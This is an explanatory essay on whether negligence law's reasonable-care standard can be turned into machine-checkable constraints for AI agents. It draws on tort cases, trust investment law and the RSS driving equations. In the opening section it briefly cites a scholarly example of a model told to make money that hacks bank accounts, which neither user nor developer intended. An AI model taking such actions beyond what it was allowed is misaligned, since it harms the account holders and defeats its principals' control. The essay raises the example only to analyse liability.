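# Can negligence law's standard of reasonable care be turned into checkable rules for AI agents?

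## What reasonable care means and what a machine can check

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. It requires everyone to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, but mostly doesn't specify in advance what that involves. After someone is harmed, a court decides whether the defendant did enough.

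AI agents strain this arrangement. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools, rather than only answering questions. Often nobody reviews each step. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) imagine an agent that draws up the plans for a public library, picks the materials and orders them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a user who tells a model to make money. The model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.

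A human employee told to "be careful" can work out from experience what that requires, but a program that screens an agent's actions can block only what somebody has defined. The question is therefore whether lawyers and engineers can write down in advance what reasonable care requires, in rules precise enough for a computer to check.

### Breach and the reasonable person

*The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) lists four things a claimant in an American negligence case must generally prove. The claimant must show that they suffered an injury (damage), that the defendant owed them a duty of care (the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others), that the defendant breached that duty by falling short of reasonable care, and that the breach caused the injury.

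Duty is seldom a problem because courts now define it very broadly. Damage and causation depend on what happens after the careless act. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. Breach is the element that a written rule of conduct could settle beforehand, so attempts to turn reasonable care into code aim to define breach in advance. Even repeated violations of such a rule would not give anyone a claim unless they caused damage.

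In the United States a jury usually decides breach, and judges tell jurors very little about what "reasonable" means. John Gardner's *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* argues that this openness is the purpose of the standard. The reasonable person embodies no particular theory of how to behave, so the law can leave the question to whoever finds the facts, jury or judge, to answer by ordinary standards of justification. Courts do add some detail about roles. For instance, an English householder who does his own carpentry must show the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter. But the finding that this carpenter fell short on this day is a finding of fact. It does not become law, and the next court has to assess the next carpenter afresh. This makes it hard to extract rules from past verdicts, since a hundred verdicts on similar accidents need not establish a single legal rule.

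### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke away from its pier with five other barges and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant, called the bargee, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak before it sank.

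Was her owner careless to leave her unattended? Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees, found that they yielded no general rule, and then explained why they could not. What an owner must do depends on three quantities that change with the place and the weather: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

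B < P × L.

Suppose a precaution costs $20,000 a year and would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $3 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $3,000,000, or $30,000 a year, which exceeds the cost of the precaution, so a defendant who skipped it was negligent. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $15,000 and skipping the precaution was reasonable. The break-even probability is about 0.67%, and few defendants have records good enough to show whether their risk was above or below it. P, the probability of loss, covers only the risk that the precaution would have removed, as the incremental cost-benefit test used in data security makes explicit.

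Hand did no arithmetic. He held only that, in a crowded harbour during the short days of January and the rush of wartime traffic, it was fair to require a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless he had some excuse. He left open whether one was required at night, and remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". A programmer would find this holding more useful than the formula, whose inputs are mostly guesses. The holding has a place, a time window, a condition that someone can observe, and an exception clause (the part of a rule, usually beginning with "unless", that lists when the rule does not apply).

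Sometimes the numbers do exist. Jaeger describes a case in which a company blamed its bank for paying forged cheques because the bank examined only a random sample of signatures. Examining every cheque would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any extra forgeries. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the bank. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many courts follow, lists likelihood, severity and burden as the "primary factors" in reasonable care, but doesn't say they are the only ones.

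Scholars dispute how far the formula describes what courts do. According to Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two appeals judges who endorsed the formula, never managed to use it to resolve the negligence issue in any case. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015) argues that removing it from negligence law would amount to repudiating a hundred years of legal practice and theory.

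In five experiments, Jaeger had 1,046 participants read simple accident cases that gave B, P and L in plain language and judge whether the defendant had acted unreasonably. They were harsher when B was less than P × L, as the formula predicts. But they were also harsher when the risk was higher, especially when harm was more probable, regardless of how B compared with P × L. This persisted even when the experimenter told them what the cost-benefit analysis recommended. Reading a short case is different from sitting through a trial, but if jurors think like this, a program that computed the formula perfectly would mispredict some verdicts, mainly by clearing defendants who risked a probable harm because preventing it was expensive.

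### Why common practice does not settle the matter

Rules copied from what careful firms already do cannot fully capture reasonable care, as Hand (1932) explained in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The weather bureau's evening broadcast had predicted stronger winds, but the tugs' masters missed it because the only radio receivers aboard were their own private sets, which did not work.

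The tugs' owner could say that hardly anyone in the trade did better: only one line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that reasonable care and common practice usually coincide. He denied that practice is the measure, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a cheap new device. "Courts must in the end say what is required", he wrote. (That went further than he needed to go, since he also found no settled custom about radios at all. Some tugs had them and some did not.)

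So following a rule copied from industry practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but it may no longer be enough once something better and inexpensive comes on the market. Choi applies the same reasoning to AI developers. Meeting industry standards will not protect them if the whole industry lags, though courts would not expect them to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established among practitioners. The main exception is for doctors and lawyers, whom courts judge by the customs of their profession. Choi suspects that this more forgiving test would suit AI better while its methods are changing so fast.

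### Rules, standards and open texture

A rule, such as "stop at 50 metres", fixes in advance what must be done, while a standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves that to be judged on the facts. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. He notes that rules therefore cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules seem well suited to an agent that repeats the same kind of action many thousands of times, since the drafting cost is spread over all those actions.

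Specific rules fit some situations badly. A rule that a bargee must be aboard in daylight is too broad on a calm day in an empty dock, and too narrow on a night when a storm is coming. Drafters can add exceptions, but every exception is another rule with the same defect. Gardner, who traces this argument to Aristotle, thinks that in some situations the relevant reasons are so many and so varied that no set of rules can do them justice, and that lawmakers then do best to include a "non-rule", the reasonable person, in the rule. He also describes a steady pull back toward detailed rules, as people want to know in advance where they stand and judges keep supplying detail. In 1957 the British Parliament removed a mass of judge-made detail about how a reasonable man reacts to provocation, but within a few decades the courts had added more.

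Another difficulty is that nobody can foresee every case a word will have to cover. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) notes that he had empirical concepts in mind. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart carried the idea into law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and toy cars.

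Hart's opponent Lon Fuller replied with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that local people want to put up in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) retells the dispute in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's truck is a harder problem for a programmer than Hart's bicycle. A longer definition of "vehicle" can settle whether bicycles count, but the truck already fits any sensible definition, and it is still unclear whether a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe should apply to it.

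Precedent can reduce the number of doubtful cases. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain the philosopher John Horty's theory that courts rank one reason above another in each decision. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its dangerous speed matters more than its recreational use, a later court must treat a motorised scooter the same way. An ambulance introduces a reason that no court has weighed yet, so the court is free to decide either way. This approach is promising for words like "vehicle", but it helps less with reasonable care if Gardner is right, because jury findings don't establish a ranking of reasons.

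"Reasonable" is vague but still has meaning, as Zipursky (2015) argues in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, and plenty of conduct is plainly careless. But the vagueness is often deliberate. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for writing law as executable code, acknowledges that "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to translate into code because lawmakers want room for context. It treats tax, financial regulation, data protection and the rules for operating machines as more tractable.

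### What a program needs

A checkable constraint is a condition on an agent's actions that a program can test against recorded facts. For example, a European Union rule limits lorry drivers' daily driving time to nine hours, or ten hours up to twice a week. The facts are the vehicle's movements, which a device in the cab called a tachograph records. The regulation defines the term "driving time". Nine hours is the threshold, and the two longer days are the exception.

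The regulation on drivers' hours and rests is about as easy to turn into code as law gets, yet disputes over how to compute them have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) report these disputes in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* and find that even terms that look clear and are defined in the regulation cause problems. For example, somebody has to decide how to count a minute in which the lorry moves for twenty seconds.

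Exceptions need their own machinery. Catala, a programming language for statutes, stores each provision as a general rule with a list of exceptions, and Heydari and Leowald describe how it evaluates them:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns the result of that exception.
- If two or more apply, it reports a conflict, which signals an ambiguity for a person to resolve.
- If none applies and the condition of the general rule holds, it returns the general result.
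- If none applies and the condition fails, it reports a gap.

Such formalisation (translating a rule from ordinary language into logic, mathematics or code) can be useful before anyone runs an agent. Work with Catala exposed a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits. The software had departed from the legislature's intent on some fine distinctions.

Hand held that the bargee should be aboard during working hours "unless he had some excuse". Apart from the excuse, this is quite easy to turn into a checkable rule. A boarding log, a clock and the barge's position supply the facts, though someone must define "aboard" and "working hours". The drafter can list some excuses, such as illness or a substitute on deck, but cannot list every good one. A log also could not have settled whether the bargee in the actual case had an excuse. The court concluded that he had none partly because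 he had made up a story about where he was.

### Correct, obeyed, accepted

Claims that a system "provably complies with the law" tend to conflate three questions: whether the written rule states the law correctly, whether the system obeys the rule, and whether a court will accept the rule as a measure of reasonable care.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks an agent's actions against constraints as they happen and can block them. If an agent may spend up to $10,000 without human approval, a monitor may be able to guarantee that no single order exceeds that limit. But the limit itself may not be sensible for, say, a small charity, and a jury could still find a particular $9,000 order careless.

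Computer proof is limited in the same way. If a program passes the checker that Heydari and Leowald propose, its outputs are guaranteed to follow from the formalised rules, but those rules may not translate the law faithfully. Heydari and Leowald report a test in which the language model GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, but code with valid syntax can still misstate the law.

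Normally, a legislature enacts a law, an official applies it, and a court can disagree with both. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) discusses the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's warning that law in the form of code will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". AI agents raise this danger because whoever writes a constraint for them also interprets the law, and the monitor applies that interpretation to every action before any court has reviewed it.

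### The legal effects of a written rule

If a rule does reach a court, it can have anything from no effect to a decisive one.

| Effect | If the defendant broke the rule | If the defendant followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | The court disregards the rule | The court disregards the rule |
| Evidence | This counts towards breach, and the jury may disagree | This counts towards reasonable care, and the jury may disagree |
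| Negligence per se | This is breach without further proof, subject to recognised excuses | This is helpful evidence at most |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court presumes breach until the defendant disproves it, if the presumption favours claimants | The court presumes reasonable care until the claimant disproves it, if the presumption favours defendants |
| Safe harbour | The defendant loses the protection, and the claimant must still prove breach | The defendant is not liable |

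At the time of *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal statute on ships' radios required a transmitter for calling for help. Hand held that the statute had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver to hear weather reports. A rule's purpose also matters for negligence per se, where courts look for a statute that protects people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred.

Breaking a rule usually hurts a defendant more than following it helps. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, unless a legislature has said otherwise. A legislature can do this by creating a safe harbour, though they advise care before granting one. Without a safe harbour, the law is discouraging for a company that invests in checkable constraints, because its logs may prove a violation, while a log with no violations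 is only an argument in its favour.

### Who owes the duty

An AI agent owes no duty of care today because the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not legal persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, says that telling them to obey the law is like telling cows to. O'Keefe wants to give agents legal duties without rights, as part of a programme called law-following AI. The lack of duties matters in practice because an employer is vicariously liable for an employee only if the employee committed a wrong, and an agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong in that sense.

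The duty therefore falls on people and companies. Developers owe reasonable care to everyone their systems foreseeably put at risk when they build, store and release those systems. Businesses that deploy an agent and individuals who use one owe reasonable care in how they choose and run it. Gabison and Xian expect claims against these deployers and users to take two existing forms. Negligent selection means handing a task to an agent without reasonable checks on whether it was suitable, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it. A constraint on the agent's actions is then evidence about human choices, such as who set the limit and who was supposed to read the alerts.

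## Railway crossings and trust funds: two fixed rules the law gave up

Courts and legislatures were replacing standards of care with fixed rules long before anyone wanted a computer to check them. Two well-documented American rules, both eventually abandoned, governed what drivers had to do at railway crossings and what trustees could buy with the money in their charge.

### Stop, get out and look

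A railway crossing seems easy to write a rule for, because the danger is always the same, the train cannot swerve, and a driver has few ways to avoid it. American state courts had tried several approaches. In *Scott v. St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company* (1906), the Arkansas Supreme Court treated crossing without looking and listening as negligence per se, but left the question to the jury if an ordinarily prudent person might not have expected a train just then. Pennsylvania's courts required every driver to stop as well as look and listen, even when the view was clear. Most states let the jury decide whether a driver should have stopped.

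The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question after a train going at least sixty miles an hour killed Nathan Goodman, who was driving a truck over a crossing he knew, in daylight. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but a building beside the line blocked his view until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. His widow sued the railroad, which argued contributory negligence, meaning that Goodman's own carelessness had helped cause the accident. At that time, a successful contributory negligence defense barred any recovery, but the jury found for his widow.

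In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reversed the verdict. He held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though he will seldom have to do more than stop and look. A driver who relies on not hearing a train does so at his own risk. Holmes accepted that juries usually decide what due care requires, but thought that a clear standard should be "laid down once for all by the Courts".

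Half of this rule is easy to check, since a witness or camera footage can show whether a driver stopped and got out. But the duty to get out begins only when the driver "cannot be sure otherwise", and nobody can directly observe whether that condition is met.

The rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, was driving his truck west across four railway tracks. He had stopped at the corner and looked north, but box cars on the first track hid the second, which was the main line. He listened, heard neither bell nor whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train travelling at 25 to 30 miles an hour hit him on the main line. The trial judge, following *Goodman*, ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

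In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by the time Pokora could see past the box cars, his truck may already have been in the train's path. Only eight feet separated the near rails of the two tracks, both the engine and the box cars overhung their rails, and Pokora sat about five feet behind the front of his truck. The railway argued that he could have seen about 130 feet of track slightly earlier. That would not have helped if the train was 150 feet away, and a train at thirty miles an hour covers 130 feet in three seconds.

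Getting out might not have helped either. Pokora would have had to walk forward past the box cars, look, walk back, climb in and drive on. A train at that speed covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so one that was out of sight when he looked could have hit him as he crossed. If he had left the truck on the switch track, a locomotive might have pushed the box cars into it. If he had left it near the curb, the longer walk would have made what he had seen even more out of date. While he looked one way, a train could have come from the other. Cardozo wrote that he might do better to "press forward with all his faculties alert" than to get out.

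Pokora also had some reason to rely on listening, because Illinois law required trains to sound a bell or whistle for the last quarter mile before a crossing.

Cardozo held that a jury should decide whether Pokora had been careful, and that it might still say he should have found some other way to make sure no train was coming. He agreed with the result Holmes had reached in *Goodman*, because Goodman had eighteen clear feet in which the train was plainly visible, and at his speed that was enough. The mistake was Holmes's general remark about getting out of the vehicle, which the facts did not require and which had confused the federal courts. The Court limited *Goodman* accordingly.

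Under Cardozo's opinion, a judge may make a precaution compulsory only if omitting it is so obviously negligent that reasonable people could not disagree. The rule should also grow out of what people already do, and hardly any drivers got out of their cars at crossings. Cardozo warned that without that background of experience, courts produce "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without" and apply a test that fits only ordinary situations to extraordinary ones. This is compatible with *The T.J. Hooper*, since he used custom only to limit when a judge may impose one precaution on everybody.

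### Excuses for breaking a statute

Cardozo had been much stricter about a rule that came from a legislature. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), which he also wrote, for the New York Court of Appeals, a couple were driving a buggy one night in August 1915 without the lights that a statute required. A car that had crossed the centre of the road on a bend hit them and killed the husband. The trial judge told the jurors that they could treat the missing lights as some evidence of carelessness, but did not have to.

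Cardozo held that this was wrong. Leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself", and jurors had "no dispensing power" to relax a duty that the legislature had imposed. This is the doctrine of negligence per se, and even here it had limits:

- The omission had to be unexcused. Cardozo left open what to call a breach that happened through unavoidable accident.
- The missing lights had to be a cause of the collision. Someone who breaks the statute and is hit for an unrelated reason keeps the right to damages.
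- New York courts had treated a breach of a local ordinance, as opposed to a state statute, as evidence of negligence only. Cardozo noted that critics found this distinction illogical.

The excuse became important nineteen years later. One Sunday evening, Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were walking east along Sunrise Highway on Long Island, which had no footpath, pushing baby carriages full of junk. A 1933 statute required pedestrians to keep to the left of the centre line so that they would face oncoming traffic, but Tedla and Bachek were on the right. A car hit them from behind, injuring her and killing him. The defendants relied on *Martin v. Herzog* to argue that the pair had broken a safety statute, so they were negligent as a matter of law and could recover nothing.

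But a state policeman testified that very few cars were going east, while Sunday night traffic was very heavy on the westbound side, where the statute required the pedestrians to walk. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, Lehman (1939) upheld the verdict in their favour. He reasoned that the legislature wanted pedestrians to be safer and could not have meant them to obey when obeying was more dangerous.

Lehman reconciled the two cases by distinguishing two kinds of safety statute. Some require an additional safeguard, such as lights on a vehicle. Courts can enforce these rigidly because obeying them cannot add to the danger, even if the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary. Others are rules of the road, which coordinate people under usual conditions. In unusual conditions, strict obedience "may defeat the purpose of the rule and produce catastrophic results". A pedestrian who ignores such a rule without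 good reason is still at fault. Two judges dissented, relying on *Martin v. Herzog*.

Lehman's distinction is useful for drafting constraints for a machine. A rule needs no exception clause if obeying it never makes things worse. Keeping a log or showing a light comes close to meeting that condition, but getting out of a truck at a blind crossing does not. The exception in *Tedla* is much harder to program than the rule in *Martin*. A program with a clock and a lamp sensor can check whether a buggy broke the lighting law. To apply the exception, it would have to compare the danger on two roadways and decide how large a difference excuses disobedience, which is the same judgment about reasonable care that the statute was supposed to replace.

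### Lists of permitted investments

In a trust, a trustee holds property and must manage it prudently for others, the beneficiaries. This duty resembles the duty to take reasonable care, and courts also judge it after the event. But it is legally distinct from negligence: it is a fiduciary duty, which arises because the trustee has accepted control of property for someone else's benefit. The trustee owes it to the beneficiaries, who sue for breach of trust, and whoever sets up the trust can generally change the investment rules. As Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2010) explain in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation*, beneficiaries usually cannot sell their interest and find it difficult to remove the trustee. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore the main check on trustees, so they pay close attention to the legal standard of prudence.

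After the bubble in South Sea Company shares collapsed in 1720, the English Court of Chancery developed a list of investments that it presumed proper for a trustee. Many American states later adopted such "legal lists", which generally favoured government bonds and first mortgages and ruled out company shares. This rule of prudence was very easy to check, because it only required comparing what the trust owned with what was on the list.

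In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), Massachusetts's highest court rejected the list. It told trustees instead to observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs", to consider the probable income as well as the probable safety of the capital, and to avoid speculation. This became known as the prudent man rule. Elsewhere the lists survived for another century. *The Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, a guide by the law firm Ashmore Law, describes how the collapse of bond values in the Great Depression led to a national reconsideration of the lists. It quotes a 1958 comment that "since the legislature cannot be omniscient, legal lists cannot be perfect". In the 1940s the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute based on *Amory*, and most states replaced their lists with the prudent man rule.

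Courts then turned the standard into something like the old lists. They generalised from the facts of earlier cases, so a decision about one bad investment became a rule about that type of investment. They continued to favour government bonds and to regard shares as speculative. Gardner describes this tendency towards detailed rules, which here affected a standard that judges had adopted specifically to avoid them. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that bankers joked about large fortunes becoming small ones when banks managed them in trust.

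Courts also judged each investment separately, which modern portfolio theory shows is a mistake. Suppose one share gains 20% in a wet year and loses 10% in a dry one, and another does the opposite. Each share is risky alone, but a trust that puts half its money in each earns 5% every year. A list that screens investments one at a time would reject both. A share's risk to a particular trust depends on what else the trust owns, so no list of individual investments can be reliable, even if it is kept up to date. A program that approves an agent's purchases one by one has the same limitation.

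The Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model law for states to enact, returned to a standard and tried to keep it from turning into fixed rules again. Trustees must follow an overall strategy with risk and return objectives reasonably suited to the trust. Courts must judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and no type of investment is off limits in itself. The Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) took effect in January 2004, and every state now has some version of the rule. In Canada, Alberta still had a legal list in 1998, when its justice minister asked the Alberta Law Reform Institute to help decide whether to replace it with the prudent investor rule.

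### What happened when the rules changed

States adopted the new rule in different years, so researchers could measure its effect. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2007), in *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, used the annual reports that banks in the Federal Reserve System must file on the trusts they manage. The data cover 1986 to 1997, when 35 states adopted the rule, nine of them in the final year. Some versions of the analysis used employee benefit funds as a control group, because federal law governs those funds and the state reforms did not affect them.

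After a state adopted the rule, its institutional trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their portfolios in stock and correspondingly less in "safe" investments. This was an increase of 3 to 10% in their stockholdings, which implies that stocks already made up nearly half of the portfolios. The reform explains roughly 10 to 30% of the total rise in stockholdings over the period. Rising share prices seem to explain most of the rest.

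The effect is modest as a share of each portfolio, but the sums are large. These institutions reported about $760 billion in private and charitable trusts at the end of 2006, and the same proportional shift in that total would be between $11 billion and $34 billion. The law changed behaviour even though people setting up trusts had always been free to write their own investment terms.

More stock also brings more risk, so *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) used bank reports and trusts' income tax returns to examine how trustees managed that risk. According to their later summary in *Risk Management and the Prudent Investor Rule*, the additional stock went to trusts that could better tolerate risk. Bank trustees also rebalanced more often, buying and selling to keep the mix of investments near its target. The reform's supporters would have hoped for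 these results, which are evidence that professionals can follow an open standard sensibly.

These studies measure the effect of removing the case-by-case restrictions that had grown up under the prudent man rule. They can't show the effect of the original lists, because most states had abandoned those decades earlier. They also track what trustees held and how they managed it, not whether beneficiaries ended up richer. But if judge-made restrictions on stock still held trustees back in the 1980s, an outright ban probably held them back more.

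### The argument over rigidity

Neither failure shows that fixed rules are bad in general. Fixed rules have advantages, and both *Goodman* and the legal lists had them.

The usual argument for fixed rules is that people can plan around them. A trustee who bought only listed bonds knew that the purchase was presumed proper, whatever happened to the price. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, quotes several eminent lawyers who make this argument, including Kaplow and Schauer, and then attacks it. Schauer concedes that a rule will sometimes give a worse result in a particular case, and asks how many such results are worth tolerating so that people can plan.

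Rules are also easy to enforce. Under *Goodman*, a judge could decide a case without a jury, and under a legal list, a court could check a trust's investments against the list. Under the prudent investor rule, the parties may have to argue about the strategy of an entire portfolio.

Equal treatment is perhaps the most serious advantage of a fixed rule. The jurors in *Martin v. Herzog* had been free to decide how seriously to take the missing lights, so two drivers who did the same thing could have been judged differently. An open standard can also let in the prejudices of whoever applies it. Gardner cites the legal scholar Mayo Moran's finding that courts often exonerated boys who knowingly played somewhere dangerous, because they had reasonably yielded to temptation, but routinely rejected the claims of girls whose behaviour seemed much less dangerous. A fixed rule about trespassing on railway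 land, for example, would at least have applied equally to boys and girls.

Raban accepts that lawyers find rules easier to predict, but argues that this is the wrong kind of predictability. Lawyers predict what a court will do with known facts, while everyone else wants to know in advance how their actions will turn out. Most people never read the rules and rely on ordinary expectations about what is fair and sensible. A vague standard that follows those expectations may surprise people less than a precise rule that does not.

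Raban's best example is a Michigan statute that stopped people from recovering insurance benefits for losses incurred more than a year before they sued. One insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before refusing his claim. Citing predictability, the state's supreme court applied the clear words of the statute and limited him to losses from the year before he sued. To recover the earlier losses, he would have had to sue before he knew the insurer would refuse his claim.

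*Goodman* fits this account well. After the accident, any lawyer could have told Pokora that he would probably lose in federal court. But a driver who crossed the way every other driver did would have been astonished to learn that the law required him to get out and walk onto the tracks.

Raban's argument fits the trust lists less well. Professional trustees knew the rules and could predict exactly how courts would apply them. The rules failed because the investments they listed were poor. Raban acknowledges that insurers and other "sophisticated repeat players" do consult the law beforehand, though he thinks even they cannot foresee every situation in which a literal reading will surprise them. Companies that deploy AI agents are also repeat players, and they can have a program check a rule before every action, so fixed rules may well be more predictable for them. Raban's argument applies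 better to the people an agent deals with, who will not have read its constraints and will expect it to behave with ordinary care.

Raban argues from examples and does not count how often rules or standards defeat people's expectations, so the argument is plausible but unproven. Raban also ends by warning that vague standards can hide arbitrariness and injustice, and that they depend on competent lawyers acting in good faith.

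Raban draws on Fuller to explain why some subjects are hard to govern by clear rules. Fuller compared certain problems to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. His example was choosing positions for a football team, where moving one player changes where everyone else should go. An investment portfolio has the same structure. So does Pokora's crossing, where the value of getting out to look depended on the box cars, the place to park, the length of the walk and the speed of the train.

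Raban concedes in a footnote that drafters could presumably turn a vague standard into a test with many weighted factors, though with considerable difficulty and risk of error. He adds that such a test would be as different from a clear rule as the standard it replaced. That is true for a driver at a crossing, who cannot weigh fifteen factors in a few seconds, but a computer can do so, and in the same way every time. An AI agent could therefore follow rules much more complicated than "stop and get out", including rules about a whole portfolio. Somebody would still have to choose the factors and their weights, and justify them to a court if the agent caused harm.

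## Driving: a duty of care written as equations

Engineers have tried harder in driving than in any other field to choose such factors in advance and publish them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driving systems. They describe RSS as a formal interpretation of the duty of care. It is meant to define in metres and seconds what tort law describes only as "reasonable care".

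They wanted rules partly because counting accidents takes too long. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. To show that a self-driving car was a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it roughly 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software.

The interpretation had three aims. It should agree with how people understand the law. It should be useful in practice, because a car that changes lanes only when nobody else has to adjust is careful but will block traffic. And it should be efficiently verifiable, meaning that engineers can prove that a car follows it. This last aim is difficult because an action that looks harmless may lead to an accident much later.

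Avoiding every accident was not one of the aims. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay parked. RSS therefore tries to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It starts from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
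- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

Words such as "recklessly" and "careful" make these standards rather than rules, and the equations are meant to replace those words.

### The following distance

The rule about not hitting someone from behind is the simplest to formalise. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard, the rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up, and then it brakes less sharply than the front car. To be safe, the gap between them must be at least

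d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean:

- d: the minimum safe distance, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v₁ and v₂: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b₁: the least the rear car will brake once it has responded
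- b₂: the most the front car will brake

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the required following distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 40.3 and the distance to 36.3 metres.

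A short proof shows that this works. While the gap is at least d, the rear car may drive as it likes. Once the gap becomes too small, the car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because b₁ is smaller than b₂, the gap is narrowest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. The car therefore gets from one safe moment to the next without a collision, and the same argument applies to the rest of the journey.

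This is an unusually good checkable constraint. Hasuo (2022) emphasises in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that it turns a question about the future into a condition on present speeds and positions, which a program can check instantly.

### The judgment is in the parameters

The proof is equally valid at 56.5 metres and at 36.3 metres. A car that keeps a gap of 40 metres, or two seconds, breaks the rule in one case and obeys it in the other, and no mathematics can settle which of them describes reasonable care. Other assumptions make as much difference:

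| Assumptions, with both cars at 20 m/s | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above, with the rear car braking at 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead | 36.3 m |
| Response time is 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Some of these values are partly matters of fact, since engineers can measure how fast a car responds and how well it brakes on a wet road. But Hasuo takes b₁ to be the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the passengers' comfort helps to determine the gap. The value of b₂ is even more of a judgment, because the rear car cannot measure how good the front car's brakes are. A high value covers more possibilities but leads to very defensive driving. Choosing one means weighing longer gaps against the crashes they would prevent, much as in the Hand formula.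 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulation should set the parameters to "some reasonable values". The equations were supposed to define what is reasonable, but they still depend on someone judging which values are reasonable.

The same thing happens with hidden dangers. A driver who had to allow for a car approaching at any speed from behind a building could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore limits how fast hidden road users are assumed to be moving, and lets the car ignore anything faster. Under such a limit, a car passing a parked vehicle need not allow for a pedestrian who jumps out from behind it. Outside a primary school, a jury might decide that the car should have. The limits can vary with the place, but somebody has to decide which streets need different ones.

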